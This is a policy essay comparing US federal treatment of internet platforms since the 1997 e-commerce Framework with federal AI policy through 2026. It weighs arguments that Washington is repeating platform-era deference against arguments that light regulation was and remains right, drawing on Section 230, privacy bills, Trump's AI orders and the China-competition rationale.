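# Whether US frontier AI policy repeats the regulatory deference shown to internet platforms

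## What deference to platforms was, and how to measure it for AI

A government shows regulatory deference when it could impose duties on an industry, or enforce existing ones, but chooses to let the industry decide its own conduct. The usual American example is the platform era, roughly 2005 to 2016, when social networks, search engines and video sites grew to mass use under few US rules written for them. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people in and around Washington have argued over whether the federal government is showing the same deference to the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

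Some critics think Washington is repeating a mistake. Others think light regulation was right for the internet and is right for AI. A third group finds the comparison misleading because national security drives AI policy in a way it did not drive social media policy. Choosing between these views requires knowing fairly precisely how the government treated platforms, starting with policy made before Facebook existed.

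### The 1997 Framework

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a strategy for a market that barely existed. The *Framework* said online commerce could total tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century if governments took a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach". It set out five principles. The private sector should lead. Governments should avoid undue restrictions. Any necessary law should be simple, predictable and minimal. Officials should not assume that sixty years of rules for telecommunications, radio and television fitted the internet. Legal principles should be consistent across state and national borders.

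The first argument for all this was that online business models had to change quickly, so rules would probably be out of date by the time governments finished writing them, especially rules tied to one technology. The second was that unnecessary rules would raise prices and reduce supply. This is an early official version of the innovation-first framing, which holds that rules should wait because early regulation does more harm by holding back innovation than it prevents.

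A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce still wanted government to prevent fraud, protect intellectual property and keep markets competitive. It preferred to monitor electronic payment experiments case by case for the time being, but conceded that self-regulation might not be enough in the long run. It favoured industry's own efforts on privacy but promised that "we will reevaluate this policy" if those efforts failed. It warned more bluntly that government might have to act on children's data if industry did not deal with the problem promptly. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998, but it has never passed an equivalent for adults.

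Clinton also directed the heads of executive departments and agencies to follow the Framework's principles in anything they did about electronic commerce (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). In November 1998, the United States and Australia agreed in a joint statement that the private sector would lead and that governments should avoid unnecessary rules (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1998). A law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet*, contrasted the Framework with the heavy regulation of telephones and broadcasting, but also described it as reflecting the deregulatory mood of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That act contained Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post.

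### The privacy law that Congress did not pass

Fifteen years later, the Obama administration acknowledged a gap in this arrangement. The White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012) said that most federal privacy statutes applied only to specific sectors, such as health care, education and financial services, or to children online. Much of the personal data used on the internet therefore had no comprehensive federal protection. The administration proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven parts: individual control, transparency, respect for the context in which people gave their data, security, access and accuracy, limits on collection, and accountability.

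The plan had two tracks. On one, the Commerce Department would bring together companies, privacy advocates, state attorneys general and academics to write codes of conduct. Companies could choose whether to adopt a code, but once a company publicly did so, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, could hold it to that code. On the other, Congress would write the seven rights into law and let the FTC and the states enforce them directly. The FTC would review proposed codes, within perhaps 180 days, and a company that followed an approved code would be safe from enforcement of the statute. Congress would also override state laws that conflicted with the new rights.

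A request for binding law is hard to call deference. But only the voluntary track could start without Congress, and there the administration relied on promises. A White House release of February 2012 announced the advertising industry's promise not to pass people's browsing data to companies that might use it for other purposes, such as employers making hiring decisions.

The binding track produced no law. The administration published a draft bill in February 2015, which lawyers at the firm Wiley called "almost certainly a non-starter" that every side had already criticised (*President's Controversial Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act Informs Federal Privacy Dialogue*). Privacy scholars complained that the bill could override stronger state rules on fingerprints and facial scans (Singer 2015, *White House proposes broad consumer-data privacy bill*). By 2016 the whole effort had produced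 few new controls for consumers, according to Singer's *Federal Efforts In Data Privacy Move Slowly*. Jonathan Mayer, a technologist who took part in the negotiations, later blamed the government's "habit of punting" hard technology questions to working groups (Stanford CIS, *The Last Time Congress Threatened To Enact Digital Privacy Laws*).

The lack of a comprehensive federal internet privacy law outlasted the platform era. *Internet Privacy* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no such law. It was published after Facebook had disclosed the possible misuse of up to 87 million users' data. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that there was still none in September 2026, although members of Congress had proposed major bills in 2022, 2024 and April 2026.

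### Posture, causes and results

Arguments about this history often conflate three things that are quite easy to separate: the government's posture (what it did), the causes (why it did it) and the results (what harm or benefit followed).

The US had no general federal privacy law for adults in either 1997 or 2026, but for different reasons. In 1997 officials held back on principle, whereas in the 2020s committee leaders of both parties wanted a law but could not agree on how far it should displace state laws. A privacy lawyer told Quinlan that some of the bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states would not give up their own statutes, and that Congress ranked the economy, immigration and national security higher. The absence of a law is therefore not enough to show that industry blocked it. Deadlock is also not strictly deference, which involves a choice, though the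 effect on companies may be the same.

A new motive can also lead to the same deference. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the security of frontier models. It followed months of reported debate inside the administration, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, in which one side raised a national security concern, that advanced models could speed up cyberattacks. The resulting framework is voluntary for developers. So evidence that security concerns drive AI policy does not settle whether the policy is deferential.

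Results are the hardest of the three to establish. By 2012, US online retail sales were $145 billion a year, according to the Obama White House. The Facebook disclosure followed in 2018. Defenders of light regulation can cite the sales and critics can cite the disclosure, but neither is evidence of what light regulation caused without some idea of how platforms would have developed under stricter rules. Public opinion also changed. The industry was popular when officials deferred to it in 2010. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, an essay by Michael Frank for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2015, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans still thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. It dates the turn in opinion to the 2016 election.

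### Six measures

Posture is the part that outsiders can observe. Six measures capture most of it, and each has a rough reading for platforms.

1. Binding duties. The test is whether federal law requires companies to do anything in particular about the technology, with a penalty if they do not. For platforms it mostly did not, outside the sectors with their own statutes. A voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise to the government that creates no new legal duty, does not count as a duty here, however detailed it is.

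2. Exposure to liability. The question is whether people whom a product harms can sue with some prospect of winning. Section 230 shut out many suits over users' posts. The 1997 authors had also worried that inconsistent local tort law would multiply litigation, and they wanted contracts to be able to choose the rules on liability. For software in general, licence agreements and private settlements decide most disputes, and CSIS's Frank found the law on negligence and physical harm still poorly defined in 2023.

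3. Room left for the states. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling displaces stronger ones too. A government that writes few rules and lets the states write theirs is less deferential than one that writes few rules and stops the states. The Clinton administration opposed new state taxes on electronic commerce, and the 2012 proposal would have shielded companies that kept to approved codes from state enforcement as well as federal.

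4. Enforcement of existing law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices with no new statute, and in 2012 the White House described such case-by-case action as the country's main privacy tool. How often the agency uses that power, against whom, and whether conduct changes afterwards all matter more than the existence of the power.

5. The government's own knowledge. Officials who can test a technology themselves are in a different position from officials who must take a company's word for how it works. The 1997 argument that rules go stale before they take effect was partly an admission that government would be slow to understand the thing it was regulating.

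6. Industry's influence over those who write the rules. This covers lobbying, election spending, the movement of staff between companies and government, and formal seats at the table. Influence of the last kind was official doctrine in 1997: where government had to act, the authors wanted private-sector participation to be a formal part of policy making.

Knowledge and influence are awkward measures of a government's regulatory posture, since each is partly a cause of it. The list includes them because they help distinguish a government that chose to hold back from one that could not have done much else. The six measures do not add up to a single score, because a strict duty that nobody enforces can matter less than a vague one backed by an active regulator, and a government can be hands-off by one measure and intrusive by another.

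### Federal AI policy since 2023

Under President Biden, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in July 2023, and Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that October. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists related steps: orders on AI education in April 2025, cybersecurity in June and AI exports in July, a December 2025 order directing agencies to challenge state AI rules, and March 2026 legislative recommendations for a single national standard. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order on frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. Developers may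 give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before wider release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

### Facebook and ChatGPT at the same age

A simple way to compare the two periods is to match them by years since public launch. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006 and ChatGPT in November 2022, so their fourth years ended in September 2010 and November 2026.

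| What the federal government had done by the end of year four | Facebook (September 2010) | ChatGPT (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Congress had passed no general privacy law | Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models |
| White House policy | The Obama White House had yet to publish its privacy proposal (February 2012) | Biden had signed a broad AI order (2023) and Trump had revoked it (2025) |
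| State law | The Obama White House had yet to propose overriding state privacy laws (2012) | Trump had ordered agencies to challenge state AI rules (December 2025) |
| Enforcement | The FTC had settled with Twitter over lax security (June 2010) | The FTC had brought cases over deceptive claims for AI products (September 2024) |
| Technical knowledge | The Commerce Department was consulting on a privacy paper (published December 2010) | Trump had ordered classified tests of models' cyber skills (June 2026) |

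The Facebook column shows a minimum, because by 2012 the FTC had brought dozens of cases under narrower privacy statutes, and some probably fall inside the window. In October 2009, for instance, it settled with six companies over their claims that they followed a privacy agreement between the United States and the European Union.

Even so, the matching is evidence against one simple version of the repetition story, in which Washington again failed to notice a new industry. The Obama privacy proposal came in Facebook's sixth year. On AI, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced a framework for legislation seven months after ChatGPT's release, and federal regulators soon declared that automation was no excuse for breaking existing rules. Presidents have since issued, revoked and replaced orders on AI at a faster pace than they ever did for social networks.

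The two columns nearly match on legislation. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits from advanced developers, but none had reached the House floor. By then, the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes part of the impasse to Trump's opposition to regulation. In late September, the only AI measure with a plausible path before the elections concerned consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

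The method's most obvious weakness is the choice of year zero. Moving the Facebook window six months later would take in both the Commerce Department's privacy paper and an FTC complaint against Google of March 2011, making the government of that time look considerably more active. Starting in 2004, when Facebook opened to students, would make it look less active. ChatGPT is also an odd marker, since it was one product of a company that had been building models for years. A list of actions also doesn't weight them by importance, so an order that one president signs and the next revokes still fills a cell in the table, even though it has little lasting legal effect.

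Comparing by age also leaves out what came before. Facebook grew while the 1997 doctrine was still recent and the industry was popular. By the time ChatGPT was released, legislators had been through a decade of quarrels over Facebook, so some of the faster response may reflect lessons from platforms rather than a tougher attitude to technology companies in general.

A year-by-year comparison also depends on whether the two technologies are similar enough. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared 21 features of generative AI and social media. The two shared twelve, including personalisation, the recording of what users do, and algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect, and differed on nine. For example, social media connects people to one another, while a chatbot is itself the other party to the conversation and can serve many purposes beyond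 communication. Appel judged most of the differences to be matters of degree for regulation, and counted "limited, lagging regulation" among the things the two histories share. But the paper is about content moderation, where the two technologies are most alike. The June 2026 order deals with models that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers, and Facebook had no comparable capability in its fourth year.

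## The case that Washington is repeating platform-era deference

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", that children had met predators and toxic content as a result, and that Congress now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), also records him naming Section 230 as a past mistake and calling for mandatory testing, disclosure of known risks and liability for harm.

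Blumenthal faults Congress for failing to act, while Brad Carson, a former Oklahoma congressman who is president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, faults it for passing Section 230. In *A New Section 230*, Carson (2025) opposed an expected bill to preempt state AI laws, a few months after the Senate had dropped a ten-year moratorium on such laws. He wrote that Section 230 had weakened platforms' incentive to design for children's safety, let election disinformation spread and left victims almost no way to get redress, and that preemption would do the same for AI companies. He concluded that once an industry has grown powerful without accountability, "the political will to address its harms later will fail to materialize".

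Carson extended this argument in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, published as *Learning From Section 230*. He called the 1996 statute a "meta-law", a law that settles who may govern an industry rather than how. Congress passed it when 16 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. By his account, it then kept the law from developing. Its immunity was so broad that courts never worked out case by case what platforms owed to the people they harmed. Congress could not assemble the votes to change the statute, which also blocked states from trying their own rules. He argued that preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement would create the same vacuum more quickly.

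In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a 2024 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that social media harmed society through five features that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. If a chatbot carries advertising, for example, users will struggle to tell whether it recommends a toaster because the toaster is good or because the manufacturer paid. An assistant that has learned everything about its user is also hard to leave. Schneier and Sanders think the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated, and that for AI "it's not too late".

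### The premises

Put together, these arguments come to something like this:

1. Washington left platforms largely alone while they were small.
2. By the time it wanted to regulate them, they were too embedded in the economy and politics for Congress to manage it.
3. The harms became clear late, and the public bore the cost.
4. The same companies, or new ones with the same incentives, now use the same arguments against rules for AI.
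5. AI will become embedded in the same way, so the time to act is before that happens.

The claims about platforms are about the past, the claim about companies and their arguments is about the present, and the claim that AI will become entrenched is a prediction.

The slow progress of child safety law is the best evidence that platforms became hard to regulate. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said that the Judiciary Committee had just passed four bills on the abuse of children through social media, an issue that had waited almost two decades. Congress was still working on the issue in June 2026, when the House passed a children's bill without a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to guard against harm to minors. The two senators behind the Senate's version called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House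 Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that a Senate panel unanimously approved their own bill that August. The two chambers still had to settle their differences.

Durbin also attributed the delay to the Senate itself, which he said copes badly with rapid change of any kind because the founders designed it to slow things down. If he is right, Congress might have been just as slow with a weak industry, so the delay doesn't prove entrenchment, though the Senate's slowness would still be a reason to start early.

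Courts have done more than Congress. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act*. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, explain that such cases avoid Section 230 by treating the harm as a defect in the product rather than in what users posted. So Carson's description of the consequences of Section 230 as "nearly uncorrectable" looks a little too strong, although correction came only after a generation of children had grown up with the products.

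The claim that the same companies are involved in both eras is about half true. *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) pointed out that many of the firms behind social media were also leaders in generative AI, because they had the money, computing infrastructure and data. But OpenAI was founded in 2015 and never ran a major social network in the platform era. In 2026 it endorsed the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was by then almost alone in opposing, according to a release from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*). OpenAI gives up little, however, by endorsing rules that fall mainly on other companies.

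### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The case for acting now rests on a timing problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

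Lawmakers learn about many of a technology's effects late because those effects appear only when large numbers of people use it and change their habits around it. Their control weakens because those same people, and the companies that serve them, acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. This dilemma differs from what lawyers call the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A faster Congress would ease the pacing problem, but it would still have to choose between acting before it knows the effects and acting against entrenched interests.

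On its own, the dilemma doesn't favour early action. Its first half, that regulators know too little early on, is a good argument for waiting, and close to the one the Clinton White House used in 1997. Those who want early rules therefore have to show either that regulators already know enough or that waiting to learn more is too dangerous.

Schneier and Sanders argue that experience with social media already provides the knowledge needed to regulate AI. Their case therefore depends heavily on the similarity between the two technologies. The comparison is persuasive for advertising, surveillance and lock-in, where the incentives are familiar, but much less so for a model that can break into computer systems, because social media offers no experience of that.

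*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in systems where harm spreads quickly, the case for strong intervention can weaken over time even as information improves, because late measures no longer work. It compares this to a pandemic, in which border closures do the most good before anyone has complete data. The analogy holds only for harms that spread fast and are hard to reverse, which may include some AI risks but not a misleading advertisement in a chatbot.

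Late regulation has worked more often than Collingridge's wording suggests. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often catches up. For example, governments allowed millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Regulators did best where they already understood how the harm arose, even if the technology was new. They had more trouble with new causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people and politics respond, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to present all three difficulties, so the success with cars offers limited reassurance that regulators could catch up with AI.

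Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping options open, managing entrenchment and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct. That advice differs from "regulate early", because an early law can become entrenched just as a company can. Congress passed Section 230 when the internet was new, and by Carson's own account the trouble was that nobody could change it afterwards.

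Carson's proposals in 2026 fit this reading better than his slogan about repeating history does. He told the committee that if Congress wants to displace state law, it should first build a framework that can adapt. Agencies would set liability standards for different categories of risk and revise them over time. Government purchasing and legal safe harbours would encourage companies to submit to independent audits. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, priced according to what their systems can do. None of this requires Congress to know what AI will look like in ten years, so this version of the argument is the least vulnerable to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on.

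### What the argument can afford to lose

The argument would hold without several of its premises. If Washington was more active against platforms than critics remember, the argument still holds as long as the action was too weak to change much. It also holds if the leading AI developers are new companies with better intentions, because customers, investors and dependent businesses entrench a company whoever runs it. If AI's harms appear early rather than late, the argument gets stronger. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes had already arrived. If so, Congress could not claim ignorance as an excuse.

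The case that Washington is repeating platform-era deference depends on the claim that entrenchment will make AI harder to regulate later. If Congress could regulate AI about as easily in 2030 as in 2026, waiting to learn more would be sensible. The case also assumes that early rules would do some good, and defenders of light regulation reply that earlier rules for platforms might not have helped.

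AI's early period may already have ended. Platforms were small when Congress passed Section 230, whereas OpenAI was worth about $90 billion within a year of launching ChatGPT, according to Schneier and Sanders. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) add that AI reaches people through search engines, browsers and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. They compare this to shortcuts that programmers leave in software, which make each later change harder. If they are right, some of AI's entrenchment comes from these older channels, and a law aimed only at a few frontier developers would miss it.

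### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

Blumenthal, Carson, Schneier and Sanders argued for action and did not make forecasts tied to specific dates, but the implications of their premises can be checked against the record of 2025 and 2026.

| If Washington is repeating the platform era | Evidence against |
|---|---|
| Congress passes no law that backs safety duties for frontier developers with penalties | Congress passes such a law |
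| Federal leaders try to displace state AI laws without comparable federal duties | Federal proposals leave stronger state laws standing, or match them |
| Officials prefer voluntary arrangements and retreat when companies object | Officials impose duties over companies' objections and keep them in place |
| Reports of harm lead to hearings and committee votes but not statutes | Congress legislates soon after the harms become known |
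| Rules become harder to pass as the industry grows | Political support for rules grows faster than the industry's power to resist them |

The absence of a federal AI law may reflect only deadlock, as with privacy. An attempt to stop the states from regulating is stronger evidence of deference because someone has to choose it. Carson partly anticipated the timing of such an attempt. He warned of a new push for preemption in September 2025, and Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI rules that December, although Carson had expected a bill.

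The prediction that rules get harder to pass may be the most doubtful. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026), who runs the research institute Data & Society, sees unprecedented public opposition to the industry in the November 2026 midterms, though she otherwise firmly supports the repetition view. She expects the companies to spend heavily on winning back the new Democratic majority. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also sees an appetite for AI rules in that Congress, though any bill must get past a president who favours a light touch.

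### From similar words to similar policy

The weakest step in this case is the inference that officials will treat AI as they treated the internet because they talk about it in similar terms. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI developers "don't need the government to tell them" to slow down (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026), a view the Clinton White House could have endorsed in 1997. But Johnson's reason was that a moratorium on development would lose the country its edge over China, while the 1997 Framework's main arguments were that rules would go stale and raise prices. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) dates the spread of the newer argument, that cutting safety oversight brings security through AI dominance, to 2022.

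Industry warnings sometimes seem to decide policy. In May 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, derailed a planned order on reviewing AI models with a phone call to the president, according to officials quoted by Lawfare. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing and give China the lead. The order Trump signed that June bars mandatory licensing, which fits well with the view that Washington is repeating its deference to platforms. But another source told Lawfare that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the industry's arguments may have mattered less than they appeared to.

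Later that June, however, the Commerce Department invoked its export-control powers on national security grounds, and Anthropic had to cut off its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that both restrictions ended within weeks, through informal negotiation. Neither created a lasting duty, so the general rule may still have been deferential. But nobody could have predicted the restrictions from the administration's speeches. The sociologist Alondra Nelson had already warned against taking those speeches at face value in *The mirage of AI deregulation* (2026). Her examples of intervention under a deregulatory label include immigration controls and federal investment in private firms.

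In 2024 leading congressional Democrats attacked SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as bad for innovation, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. California has since enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Senators' tough words are also a poor guide to whether Congress will regulate AI. The Senate's leaders held a series of AI forums in 2023, where Haven herself spoke, and in 2024 they produced a "roadmap" advising committees to consider various concerns. Blumenthal hoped to present legislation by the end of 2023, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. In 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, his bill with Senator Josh Hawley to ban AI companions for minors. At the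 vote, he said he was done with companies asking for trust and warned that the bill was "not across the finish line", according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

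## The case that light regulation worked and should be repeated

Some people would count those stalled bills as a success. They think Washington was right to leave the internet alone while it grew, and should leave AI alone too until someone identifies a specific harm that existing law can't cover. The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for this position. Under this approach, people are free to try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to stop them has to show that serious harm is likely.

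### Would earlier rules have helped?

*Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, a January 2025 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responds to the argument that light regulation of AI would repeat the mistakes made with internet platforms. It argues that Americans never agreed on what a better online world would be, though critics assume early regulation would have produced one. Some people wanted platforms to take down more posts, while others wanted them to take down fewer. A ban on collecting data for targeted advertising would have protected privacy, but users might have had to pay for subscriptions instead. Keeping children off social media would have spared them some harms but also prevented some friendships.

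People who shared a goal still disagreed about how to reach it. Privacy bills stalled over preemption, whether individuals could sue, and whether companies needed permission before collecting data or only had to let people opt out. Laws that pass can also backfire. ITIF gives the example of regulation against online sex trafficking, which can put sex workers in danger. If lawmakers can't agree on social media rules now, they probably couldn't have agreed twenty years ago, when they knew less.

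This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the right rules were obvious in 2006. It is a much weaker argument for restraint, because the uncertainty about whether early rules would have helped also applies to whether they would have done damage. ITIF says it is impossible to predict what AI will do to the world over twenty years, but it also predicts that regulating AI prematurely could have a "massive" economic cost.

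Specific bills offer more concrete evidence. In *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media*, Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that politicians adopted Facebook's old motto just as Facebook was giving it up. A 2021 bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar would have let the health secretary define health misinformation and let users sue platforms whose algorithms promoted it. Klobuchar had strongly criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, yet her bill would have given his administration the power to define misinformation too. The following year, Minnesota legislators considered banning large platforms from using algorithms to target users' posts at minors. They didn't specify which algorithms, so the ban would have covered all of them, including one that shows the newest posts first.

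Weissmann acknowledges that few such bills became law, so most of the damage is hypothetical. The timing also complicates her case, because the bills came after Washington had held back for more than a decade and voters had turned against the industry. A supporter of early regulation could blame them on the delay. She finds the AI bills gentler, since several only ordered studies, and points out that some laws already cover AI. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has reviewed AI-enabled medical devices for years.

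Both think tanks defend light regulation but make an exception for privacy. ITIF says Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago, and R Street lists one among the carefully considered ideas that Congress neglected.

### The order, the speech and the Action Plan

This view became official policy in January 2025, when Trump signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" in his first week back in office. The order called for the country to retain its dominance in AI, and it emphasised free markets as the driver of innovation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

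Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an international AI summit in Paris that February. He told the European Union that it was "late to the race" because its digital rules had held back technology, and urged it to follow the American approach. He also said that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", since established companies can absorb costs that would put a newcomer out of business.

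Decent evidence supports the point about incumbents, and some of it comes from an opponent of Vance's wider claim. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford 2024) cites a 2022 study which found that many apps left Google's app store after Europe's main privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor who generally defends European regulation, accepts that such a law may entrench the biggest companies. But a legislature can avoid much of this problem by applying a rule only to the largest developers, as California did in SB 53.

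*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), the strategy that the order commissioned, has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under the plan, the White House science office is to ask businesses and the public which existing federal rules hinder AI. The budget office is to work with every agency to find, revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements between agencies that unnecessarily hinder AI. The plan also includes a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past cases.

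The Plan is more cautious toward the states than its tone suggests. It says AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. It recommends that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's own powers. Yet the Plan also says Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, though it doesn't specify which laws qualify. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* described this approach as another attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

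The Plan departs furthest from leaving developers alone in its proposals on evaluation. One chapter proposes building an "evaluations ecosystem", and another calls for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. The Plan recommends that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and help gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It also recommends that the Commerce Department remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. These recommendations to agencies could increase what the government knows about AI, but they don't oblige developers to do anything.

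### The Plan and the 1997 Framework

Much of this would have been familiar to the officials who wrote the Clinton administration's internet policy.

| Question | Clinton White House, 1997 | Trump White House, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The private sector | The private sector, with government creating the conditions for it |
| What about new restrictions? | Governments should avoid "undue restrictions" | Companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" |
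| What about old rules? | Review those that may hinder online commerce, then revise or eliminate them | Identify those that unnecessarily hinder AI, then revise or repeal them |
| What laws are acceptable? | Simple, predictable and minimal ones | At state level, "prudent" ones that do not unduly restrict innovation |
| How should states fit in? | Legal principles should be consistent across state borders | Federal money may depend on a state's AI rules |
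| What about other countries? | Legal principles should be consistent across national borders | Allies should build on American technology |
| What if problems appear? | Reconsider self-regulation of privacy if it fails | Keep watch for misuse, theft and unforeseen risks |

In the rows on leadership, restrictions and old rules, the two administrations' statements nearly paraphrase each other. Both administrations also believed the technology was too young for detailed rules. In 2025 the White House explicitly deferred to developers on open models, whose weights anyone can download, writing that the decision on whether to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer".

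The two policies differ mostly in purpose. Clinton's officials wanted an open world market and expected other governments to agree on how to run it. Trump's officials want "global dominance" and compare the contest over AI to the space race. The 2025 Plan also recommends that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". None of the five 1997 principles resembles this condition, which affects only companies that want federal contracts, though these include some of the largest AI developers.

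The last row matters most for deference. The 1997 warnings about privacy and children's data were threats of government action, although Congress acted only on children's data. The Plan's phrase "constant vigilance" commits the government to watching but does not specify what would make it step in.

### The argument from competition with China

The largest addition to the case since 1997 is competition with China. The White House says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The argument also depends on three premises that are usually left unstated: that China is close enough to win the race, that American rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and that losing would be worse than the harms the rules might prevent. If all of that is true, even a sensible safety rule could be a mistake. ITIF makes an economic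 version of the argument, saying that the country can't afford premature AI rules while it is losing ground to China in a range of industries.

Platforms and some legislators made much the same case when Congress considered regulating platforms. In a 2018 hearing on Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that tight rules on technologies such as facial recognition could give Chinese companies an advantage. At a 2021 committee session on antitrust bills, Representative Steve Chabot said such legislation was no way to innovate "if we want to compete with China", and the Democrat Eric Swalwell also feared losing ground to China. Google said in 2022 that one of the bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, threatened national security. The bill failed. Bradford, who collected these examples, says such bills failed because of relentless lobbying and notes that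 their opponents in Congress consistently cited innovation and global competitiveness.

The China argument was in use well before ChatGPT. Zuckerberg made a narrower version of it four years before the spread of the AI version that Abiri describes. By 2021, the argument had begun to move from platforms to AI. That year Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, criticised the EU's proposed AI Act. He wanted Europe as an innovation partner against China, and said it had made a mistake by starting with regulation.

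The companies argued that both antitrust law and facial recognition rules would benefit China. That history is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Congress passed few of the rules that platforms warned about, so nobody found out whether China would have gained from them.

The premise about military power is much stronger for AI than for internet platforms. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems plainly affects national defence, while whether Google may rank its own services first has little to do with it. Even a short lead in finding and exploiting such weaknesses could matter in a way that a lead in online shopping never did.

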